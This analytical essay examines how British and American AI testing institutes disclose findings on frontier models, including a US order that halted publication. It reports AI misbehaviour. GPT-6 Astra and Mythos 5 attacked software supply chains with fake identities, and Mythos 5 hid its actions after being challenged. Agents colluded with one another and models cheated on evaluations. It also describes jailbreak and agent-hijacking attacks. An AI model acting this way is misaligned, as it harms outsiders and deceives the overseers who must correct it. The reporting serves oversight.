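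Both reports confirm that the institutes shared initial findings with the developer before release. Neither discloses whether Anthropic or OpenAI read a draft, asked for deletions or had to approve the text. The critical findings on Sonnet's safeguards are some evidence that Anthropic had no veto or chose not to use it, but readers can't know what an earlier draft contained.

Readers can't tell from the reports what the developers did with the findings. Anthropic might have strengthened its safeguards before launch, planned to do so later, or decided that the weakness was acceptable. When the Sonnet report came out, it could have included a sentence for customers on whether the attacks still worked.

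The institutes wrote that nobody should take their results as showing whether a system is "safe or appropriate for release", because the findings were preliminary and covered a narrow set of subjects, and judging risk requires other information. They described the work as a "partial assessment of model capabilities at a particular point in time". The o1 report adds that it "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". On a strict reading, those other versions include the one customers used.

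This caution is justified, but readers must draw their own conclusions from comparisons. If a new model is no better at hacking than those already on sale, releasing it probably adds little to that danger. This doesn't mean the existing models were safe, and the reasoning fails if the tests were too easy or too short to reveal an improvement.

### What an outside expert could reproduce

The American hacking test is the easiest to repeat. Its 40 challenges are public, and both reports give every model's success rate on each one. An expert with access to the released model could run the test and compare results. An exact match would be unlikely, because US AISI fixed faults in some challenges without listing the fixes, and results can vary between runs. When US AISI ran Sonnet again, a month after the first run was published, the model solved 14 challenges instead of 13.

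An expert could repeat the biology tests, since the questions are public and the reports name the software packages the models could use. But US AISI published most of the scores as bar charts without exact figures, so a small difference between the new and published scores would be hard to detect.

An expert can check some of the arithmetic without running a model. The o1 report describes nine machine-learning tasks, but its table lists only eight, and the averages match those eight. The missing task, on predicting house prices, had been in the Sonnet report. UK AISI's software engineering score for o1 is 50% only if the faulty-tool tasks count as software engineering, but the report lists them under general reasoning. Neither discrepancy changes the broad findings, but readers couldn't have noticed either one from the headline figures, which shows why detailed tables are worth publishing.

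UK AISI reports that o1 solved 36% of 13 apprentice-level hacking tasks, but readers cannot reproduce that figure from the task count, because four tasks would be 31% and five would be 38%. The institute may have weighted the tasks or used a different total. The report refers readers to "Section 3.3" for the scoring mechanism, but that section is about American experts reading transcripts.

Outsiders have no access to the 32 private hacking tasks. The reports describe a few of them in a line each, such as breaking out of a restricted part of a computer system, so an expert could build a similar task. But that task might be easier or harder than the original, so a different score would prove little.

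The safeguard tests are only slightly more open. Some of the requests came from a public set, and US AISI printed the full instructions for its automatic grader. An expert would still lack the attacks and the helpful-only model that did the grading. On 50 sample answers, the grader's score matched that of US AISI's staff exactly on 32 and came within one point on 47. Staff had adjusted the grader using those same answers, so its scores probably matched theirs less often on new ones.

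The pre-release models can be tested again only if the developers kept copies and allow access to them. The transcripts are unpublished. For o1, hacking specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the model might perform in real operations. The report does not include their conclusions.

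## How findings have reached the public since

The o1 report of December 2024 was apparently the last that the British and American institutes published together on a model they had tested before its release. As of 26 October 2026, UK AISI's list of its own posts included no third joint report. Neither institute appears to have explained why the series ended. One likely reason is the change of administration in Washington a month after the o1 report. Another may be the amount of work involved, because developers were soon releasing new models every few weeks.

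Testing continued, however. Some results have since appeared in summaries that name no model, in the developers' own documents, or in reports by a single institute. The two institutes published together again in July 2026, but on a Chinese model that was already available.

### Results without names

UK AISI was publishing results without naming the models before the joint reports. In May 2024 it described tests of five models that were already on sale and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so a company that had bought one couldn't look up how it had done. Several of the models answered more than 600 expert-written questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with PhD-level training. All five gave harmful answers when testers used basic jailbreaks.

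UK AISI may have used colours instead of model names to avoid ranking companies whose cooperation it needed. It had no unreleased product to protect, since anyone could already use all five models. In its progress report of the same day, UK AISI promised to share more about its pre-deployment tests "in due course". The first detailed results came six months later, in the Sonnet report.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 applied the same approach to two years of tests on more than 30 models. A UK government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, a model also completed a hacking task that can require ten years of experience. The testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they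 tried.

UK AISI's testers look for "universal jailbreaks", which get round a model's safety rules in general and not just for one request. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. This shows that a developer can make its safeguards much harder to break. But the government also wrote that protection "still varies across companies", without naming any. Both statements would be true if one company's safeguards had improved 40-fold and another's had not improved at all, and a hospital choosing between the two companies' models could not tell which company's had improved.

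Readers also can't tell which results depended on confidential access. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes testing "before and after deployment" without separating the two. It gives trust and openness as reasons for publishing, and calls the institute's work "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. Anonymity probably made it easier to publish the bad news about safeguards, since no company had to defend its product.

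### A passage in the developer's system card

A government finding in a system card can reach users at launch, weeks before the institute's own report, but the developer controls the document. OpenAI's card for o1 gave none of the institutes' results, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has several paragraphs on UK AISI's findings, some of them unflattering.

UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated setting where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the internet, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the task and behaved maliciously. Its actions included supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that others rely on. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers, and made some honest contributions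 first to win their trust. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, malicious behavior occurred in 2 of 500 runs.

Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified the simulation's flaws. The result is much less alarming if Astra attacks only when it has recognised that the scenario is simulated. The card explains this problem and says UK AISI was running further experiments on it. It also reports that the institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research without prompting.

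None of this appears until section 8.8 of the card, a very long document. The card's opening list of "the most important things to know" about the launch doesn't mention UK AISI's result, but it does claim that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at "staying within its authorized scope". At least one outsider, Gooding, made the finding her headline, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, written for the software security company Socket.

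The passage leaves out which version of Astra the institute tested, how long it had access and how often GPT-5.6 Sol did the same thing. OpenAI was evidently willing in principle to print such details, since the next passage reports that the private tester Apollo Research had three days with a "near-final" version. The omissions about UK AISI might therefore come from the institute's own preference or from the access agreement.

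It is also unclear who wrote the passage. OpenAI introduces the points as "UK AISI's key findings", but one of them contains "We note", where "we" could mean either organisation. The institute may have supplied the text, approved it or had no say in it. OpenAI does keep a dated log of changes to the card, including one made six days after launch that expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests.

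### Repairs described by the companies

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about flaws that CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had found in their systems. The British institute published a short note at about the same time but left the details to the companies.

OpenAI has given the most complete public account of a government finding, which concerns ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other defences. Its staff then combined them with a hijacking attack, which uses text that the agent reads to take over its behaviour. The combination worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI wrote that it fixed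 the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI described more than a dozen reports from UK AISI on weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse. Anthropic wrote that government testers had got past its classifiers with hidden instructions, false claims that a person had already reviewed the material, and text disguised by ciphers. One universal jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign part of its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack.

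These posts describe what each company did about a finding, which the joint reports of 2024 did not. They also show that a developer can describe a serious flaw in some detail after repairing it. But the companies chose which flaws to describe, and a company has little reason to publicise one it couldn't fix or decided to tolerate. The claim that the repairs worked also rests mainly on the companies' word. CAISI and UK AISI endorsed the collaboration in general terms, but neither appears to have published a retest.

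### UK AISI's named reports

UK AISI began publishing more results under models' real names in late 2025. On 26 November it described alignment tests on three of Anthropic's Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. These tests check for behaviour that goes against what developers or users want. UK AISI published this account two days after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, compared with 28 days for Sonnet in 2024.

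The 2026 reports on hacking attracted more attention. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* appeared within two weeks of Anthropic announcing the model on 7 April. An independent account mattered more than usual because Anthropic had not released the model to the public, so most readers could not try it themselves.

The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second a few weeks later, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 scored about 71% and Mythos Preview about 69%, with standard errors of around 8 points, so the difference was too small to show which was better. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks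 among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI took the results as a sign that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models.

The simulated network is easier to attack than most real ones. It has no defenders, it doesn't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end. A model that finishes the exercise can probably break into a small, badly protected company on its own, but the result doesn't show that it could break into a bank. UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can inflate a score unless testers read the records and remove the affected runs.

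UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests. Its specialists took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request in OpenAI's set. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final fix because the version OpenAI supplied was misconfigured. Customers rarely see this kind of disclosure, which is more useful to them than a general assurance that the two sides worked together.

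UK AISI published its own report on Astra on 28 September 2026, 25 days after the launch, with a comparison missing from the system card. The institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. The system card's figure was 60 in 499, or 12%. The institute had probably changed the test or the way it counted, so the difference between the card's figure and the later one is not evidence of a trend.

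The direction of the comparison matters more than the exact rate because OpenAI had told customers on launch day that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol. That claim may well be true across OpenAI's own tests, but on this test Astra did worse by a factor of more than four. The further experiments mentioned in the card may have produced the comparison only after launch, in which case OpenAI couldn't have included it. Either way, a customer who relied on the card alone would not have known about the comparison.

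These reports are narrower than those of 2024, since each mainly covers hacking or alignment. No title on UK AISI's list up to October 2026 indicates a comparable report on biological weapons and a named general-purpose model. UK AISI also withheld its results on that subject in 2024.

### When UK AISI's own test went wrong

The Astra test grew out of real events, some of them at UK AISI. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. The institute stopped the tests within an hour and later published an account, which Cyber Daily dates to 4 August.

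According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. They deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. So Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with about one in twelve across all models.

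In the worst case, Mythos 5 researched the open-source project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind. UK AISI found no evidence of real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

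It is uncertain whether the agents knew their targets were real. The institute conceded this about the most serious case in a passage of its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Some runs also contained an error in the instructions that made the task look impossible to solve legitimately. The error can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs without it.

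The institute admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that decision quickly enough. It also admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. The Australian newspaper Shepparton News took the incident as a sign of lax safeguards in agent testing generally.

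An agent had already shown signs of being hard to contain. In April 2026, UK AISI reported on an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source agent it had placed in an isolated environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such inferences are a particular concern for an institute that hides its projects behind code names.

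The August disclosure is the best example so far of an institute publishing something that embarrassed it. The institute named the models, counted the failures and explained the causes within a week. However, it would have had trouble keeping the incident quiet, because the agent had acted in public on GitHub, strangers had argued with it, and the institute had to contact the people affected. A fault confined to the institute's own computers would be a harder test of its openness.

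AISI also planned an independent review by METR, although the two had not yet agreed on its scope. METR is one of the institute's partners, so it is not a complete outsider. UK AISI published a further analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour on 23 October.

In December 2025 the government announced with the Trends Report that no model in the institute's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". After the incident seven months later, that was no longer true, and readers learned which models were involved only because the institute named them this time.

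### Chinese models, tested without permission

CAISI has published most freely about models from Chinese companies, which it can test after release without an access agreement.

CAISI's evaluation of three DeepSeek models, published on 30 September 2025, is far more detailed than anything it has released on an American model since o1. It ran 19 benchmarks and named the American models it used for comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. NIST called it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but said it improved only modestly on DeepSeek V3.1 and was still behind the leading American models.

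The joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release, despite the American order of June 2026 to stop publishing. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the exercise in one of ten attempts. When tested on 41 real flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 flaws.

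Working without the developer's consent limited what the institutes could test. Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, and the institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how the company hosted the model. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

The American half of the comparison probably did require consent, because the testers ran those models with safeguards disabled. The text identifies them only as the "most cyber-capable" American models. It also reports that K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting attacks, but gives no matching result for the American models because their safeguards were off. Readers can therefore compare the models' abilities but not their safeguards. More broadly, a public record made up mostly of reports on Chinese models will mostly contain faults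 in Chinese models, even if American models have similar ones.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Sometimes the public can't even tell whether a government test came before release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" version and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They complained in part that UK AISI seemed to have received the model only after the March launch. Google replied that the institute was among the outside bodies that had tested Gemini 2.5.

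Both sides could be right, because they may have meant different things by release. A test in April or May would have come after the public started using the model but before Google considered it finished and made it generally available in June. That counts as pre-deployment testing only if release means general availability. UK AISI could have settled the matter by publishing the date it received access, which would have revealed nothing about how the model worked, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

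### Who wrote the published findings

The table compares the main cases since the o1 report. For models that developers released in stages, it gives the first date when the public or selected customers could use them.

| Model | Tester | Released | Findings published | Author of the published words | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | UK AISI | 25 March 2025 | No separate report found | Google | Date of access; UK AISI's findings |
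| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and UK AISI | May and August 2025 | September 2025 | Anthropic | Number and severity of flaws left unfixed |
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI and UK AISI | July 2025 | September 2025 | OpenAI | Number and severity of flaws left unfixed |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | CAISI | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | CAISI | Private test questions |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 24 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 | UK AISI | Results outside alignment |
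| Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | 7 April 2026, to selected users | April 2026 | UK AISI | Results outside hacking |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | 23 April 2026 | About a week later | UK AISI | Working jailbreak; a check of the final repair |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Names of American comparison models in the text |
| GPT-6 Astra, system card | UK AISI | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | OpenAI, possibly with UK AISI | Version tested; length of access; comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol |
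| GPT-6 Astra, separate report | UK AISI | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | UK AISI | Results outside unsanctioned attacks |

CAISI is named as an author only on reports about the Chinese models. Its findings on American models since o1 have reached the public mainly through the companies.

### More than 40 evaluations, at least six reports

CAISI and its predecessor have published at least six reports on named models: Sonnet, o1, the DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. At least four of them came out before May 2026, when CAISI put its total at more than 40 evaluations. Dividing four by 40 doesn't give the share of its work that CAISI publishes, because four is a number of reports and 40 is a number of evaluations.

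CAISI hasn't publicly defined "evaluation". The term could mean all the tests on one model, one round of tests on one version, or the tests on a single subject such as hacking. Suppose CAISI did 40 pre-launch evaluations. If it tested ten models four times each, full reports on four of them would cover 40% of the evaluations. If it tested 40 models once each, four such reports would cover 10%. A report can also cover several models, as the one on DeepSeek did.

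The total also includes models that were still unreleased in May 2026, some of which may never reach the market. CAISI couldn't have published their results without revealing products the developers hadn't announced, so it would be unfair to count those results as withheld. On the other hand, "more than 40" is a minimum, and a larger total would lower the rate.

Publications are also hard to count. OpenAI's post on ChatGPT Agent revealed more about a CAISI finding than many official reports would, but CAISI didn't write it. If the post counts as disclosure, then perhaps a single sentence in a system card does too. But leaving the post out would mean calculating the rate as if a flaw that OpenAI described in detail were still secret.

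Britain's figures have the same problem. The Trends Report drew on more than 30 models, and by then UK AISI had published named results for only a handful. It had released some information about every model, but in a form that doesn't let readers match results to products.

Since the o1 report of December 2024, CAISI appears to have published no full report of its own on a named American model, although it has agreements with five American developers.

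## When the US government stopped publication

In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models. CAISI had not published a full report of its own on a named American model for almost 18 months, so the reports mainly at risk were those on Chinese models. The instruction came within a week of an executive order that gave security agencies the lead in measuring how well new models can hack.

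### The order of 2 June 2026

Most of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns defending computer systems against AI-assisted attacks, but Section 3 deals with unreleased models. President Trump gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models.

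The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the lead. They must consult several White House officials and the Commerce Department, which takes part through the director of NIST. The order doesn't name CAISI, although the unit had been testing models' hacking skills since 2024.

The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model is covered. It leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with others, but the preceding sentence covers the test, the threshold and the sharing of results, so it is unclear which determination this means. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, took it to mean that the director decides whether each model crosses the threshold. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, took it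 to mean that the director decides when to share results with developers and researchers. The wording most closely matches a third reading, that the director sets the threshold. The director probably has the final say on all three, since the order gives it to nobody else. A developer that disagrees has no appeal under the order, which creates no rights enforceable in court.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, with no minimum, before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. This section of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence for new models.

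The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out that the arrangement could miss dangerous models if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly or the review was too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target.

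The order doesn't require anyone to tell the public anything about this process. Officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but they don't have to publish the threshold, name the covered models or say how many they have tested. Hickok adds that Congress has no right to an unclassified summary, and that a developer's own staff may not learn their model's score if they lack security clearance.

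But the order doesn't forbid CAISI from publishing reports either, on hacking or anything else, and its classified test covers only cyber capabilities. The decision to stop publishing was separate from the order.

### The instruction to CAISI

The Wall Street Journal reported that decision on 9 June, in a story that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. White House officials had also told the unit to take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI while they finished drafting the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies.

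The story relied on unnamed "people familiar with the matter", and no written instruction appears to be public. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together, but did not confirm or deny the halt. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reported that the administration had stopped the assessments, and dated the removal of the announcement to May.

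Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing, the Journal reported. They were annoyed because they thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power and publicly called for the unit to have more money and responsibilities.

OpenAI had reason to defend CAISI, even though the office looks for faults in its products, because the likely alternative was testing led by security agencies. Those agencies might judge a model too risky and delay its launch, while CAISI was a familiar partner with no power to delay launches. OpenAI's support for CAISI is therefore weak evidence that the company wanted it to publish more.

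The halt doesn't seem to have broken any binding promise to the public. The Congressional Research Service noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, but only "as appropriate", which gave officials discretion to withhold them.

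### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the Journal's story, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreign employees inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide within hours. Five Democratic senators described these events in a letter of 3 August, released by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The government did not publish the evidence behind the order.

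The Department let a defined set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls completely on 30 June. It had negotiated these steps with Anthropic in private.

There are two accounts of why the government acted. The Department cited a national security concern, and the Congressional Research Service later described the targeted model as "showing advanced cyber capabilities". The senators wrote that the undisclosed concern was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning someone had found a limited way past the safeguards. They did not say who described it that way.

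Both accounts could be true. A narrow jailbreak is serious if it lets anyone use a model that can break into company networks. But if the model was no more dangerous than its rivals, the jailbreak alone would be a poor reason to suspend it, because UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025. The senators asked how officials would distinguish isolated jailbreaks and repairable flaws from capabilities that create an unacceptable risk.

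CAISI may have had relevant evidence. According to Transformer, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, and his office seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence and attributed the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders. This is one outlet's interpretation of a private process, and officials have not published a fuller account.

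CAISI could have published a short report after 30 June disclosing whether the jailbreak gave access to abilities that earlier models lacked, and whether Anthropic had fixed it before the Department lifted the controls. OpenAI had published similar details about ChatGPT Agent after repairing it. In this case, neither CAISI's results nor the government's finding appears to be public.

The senators argued that sudden, unexplained restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese AI company under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the suspension. This is only suggestive, because share prices move for many reasons. Still, a business that had built a product on Fable 5 had good reason to look for a second supplier.

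### Assessments of Chinese models after June

Despite the halt, the joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared on 23 July, six weeks after the Journal's story. UK AISI and CAISI updated it on 12 August. K3 scored 32% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking as of June. The institutes also disclosed that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated network attack, with the most capable succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

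Officials have not explained why this report could be published. They may have exempted Chinese models from the halt, or made an exception because UK AISI could have published its part of the work alone. The halt may also have been looser in practice than the Journal's sources thought. In any case, publication did not stop completely after June.

By August 2026, CAISI had reportedly dropped findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest evaluations of Chinese models, although it was supposed to study both under the AI Action Plan. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), raised this in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). This omission is harder to explain as secrecy about hacking, because a chatbot's answers about Chinese politics have no obvious use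 in a cyber-attack.

### Three letters from Congress

Members of both parties objected to how the administration was handling model testing, but they asked for different things.

Budd wrote first, on 26 June, to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. He supported having the NSA work alongside CAISI. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, the latest from 1 May, help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The press release four days later, Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), was blunter. Officials could have satisfied the letter's request by allowing a few reports, and the K3 assessment might count as one.

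The five senators who wrote on 3 August were Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. They sent six senior officials nine questions about the government's power to restrict models. The questions covered the standards and legal authority for a restriction, the role of each agency, the possible role of independent experts, and how a company could contest a decision. None was about the halt on CAISI's reports. The senators asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, so they evidently expected the government to be able to explain its rules without revealing secrets.

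Khanna's letter of 13 August to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was the most direct about publication. He asked for the specific justification for blocking CAISI's reports and removing the information about its agreements. He also asked whether the unit would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the Department planned to measure the danger from those models while CAISI lacked a permanent director. He wanted answers by 1 September.

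None of the three letters appears to have received a public reply. The officials may have answered privately, particularly where classified information was involved. Khanna's question about the reasons for the halt seems to have had no public answer by early December, three months after his deadline.

### A finished framework that stays secret

The White House met the order's 1 August deadline but would not say when companies would start using the framework, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

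By then, more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, explains one of their concerns, which was that the White House had previewed the framework for selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that have read the rules can prepare their next model for the review, while a start-up that hasn't may discover only after finishing a model that it should have planned for a 30-day wait.

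After Protect Democracy sued for records, the government released 132 pages in September, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond confirmation that Kratsios and another senior technology official had taken part in the discussions. In October the government withheld the framework itself in full, along with 29 related records.

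The government's index of those 30 records is more informative than the blacked-out pages. According to Bot Mutiny's description of the index, the framework is dated 31 July, but the emails and letter telling AI companies which partners could use a covered model before release begin on 25 June. The government therefore appears to have been clearing partners more than a month before it finished the rules. On 26 June, the day after the first message, the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to trusted partners, and OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. The index names no models, so any connection between the messages and these events is an inference. Officials may also have started calling the models "covered" only when they compiled the index in October.

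These dates bear on whether the framework is really voluntary. The White House calls it voluntary, while Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) calls it "the rules by which the federal government now governs" AI models. The text supports the White House's description, since a company could refuse the review without breaking the order. But by August every developer knew that the Commerce Department had used a different power to cut off foreign customers' access to two models overnight, and few would want to risk making similar action more likely by refusing.

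### Reporting to the White House

CAISSI, as the unit is now called, formally belongs to the Commerce Department. On 8 November, the Associated Press (AP) reported that the unit was not publishing its research and described its informal reporting line to the White House. The AP's sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously because they feared reprisals against current staff. They did not publicly identify the White House office involved. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the unit.

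Critics told the AP that politics could influence decisions about cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought a small unit could benefit from being closer to the president, who could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since Transformer complained in July that nobody in government or industry had to listen to CAISI. But an informal arrangement also makes interference hard to trace. If a White House aide asked by phone for a paragraph to be removed from a report, there might be no record of it, whereas a formal review would normally leave a written comment that Congress could request later.

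The unit was also in a weak position to resist such a request. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the unit's director in April. His successor, Fall, left in July after about three months. (Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure both a resignation and a removal by the White House; the AP calls it a resignation.) Since then, NIST director Arvind Raman has also served as the unit's acting director.

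In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the AP that the appointment presented model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and drew attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

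Meanwhile, the government is relying more on auditors hired by the companies. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech report of 4 December, AI companies promised at a meeting with government officials to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027. The committee will judge whether the companies have kept the voluntary accord they signed in September. It is unclear how much of the auditors' or the committee's work the public will see, or what role CAISSI will play.

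On 24 November, after the AP's story, CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft document, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the administration's term for AI, and "uplift" means the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task, such as making a weapon. The draft covers how to run a test, not how any particular model performed. CAISSI can therefore still publish its methods, but it appears not to have published a new assessment of a model since the one on K3.

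### How far the case for secrecy goes

Secrecy is easiest to defend for the classified test itself. If foreign hackers knew which attacks the test covers, they could work out which ones the US government can't detect. Hickok acknowledges this danger, though she criticizes the order. A developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it and avoid the government's preview.

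Published scores might reveal the threshold for restricting a model. Suppose CAISI reported that one model solved 60% of its hacking tasks and another solved 66%, and only the second was then restricted to a list of trusted partners. Readers could guess that the threshold lay between the two scores. Scores can also help criminals choose a tool. If one model completes a network attack in seven of ten attempts and another in one of ten, an attacker knows which model's accounts to steal. In June, officials were still designing the test, and they could release scores later but not withdraw them once published. These are good reasons for a short pause in publishing hacking results.

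They are poor reasons for withholding everything else. Publishing biology scores from public question sets reveals nothing about a classified hacking test, and neither does publishing findings about propaganda. Knowing when a test took place, what access the testers had and how many attempts they made doesn't help an attacker either. A flaw that the developer has repaired on its own servers is usually safe to describe. CAISI can guard against training to the test by publishing a score and keeping the questions secret, as it did with its private tests of DeepSeek's models.

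The argument is also weak for open-weight models. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and measure how well it hacks, so a hostile government loses little if CAISI stays silent. The businesses deciding whether to install it lose more, because most of them can't run such tests themselves.

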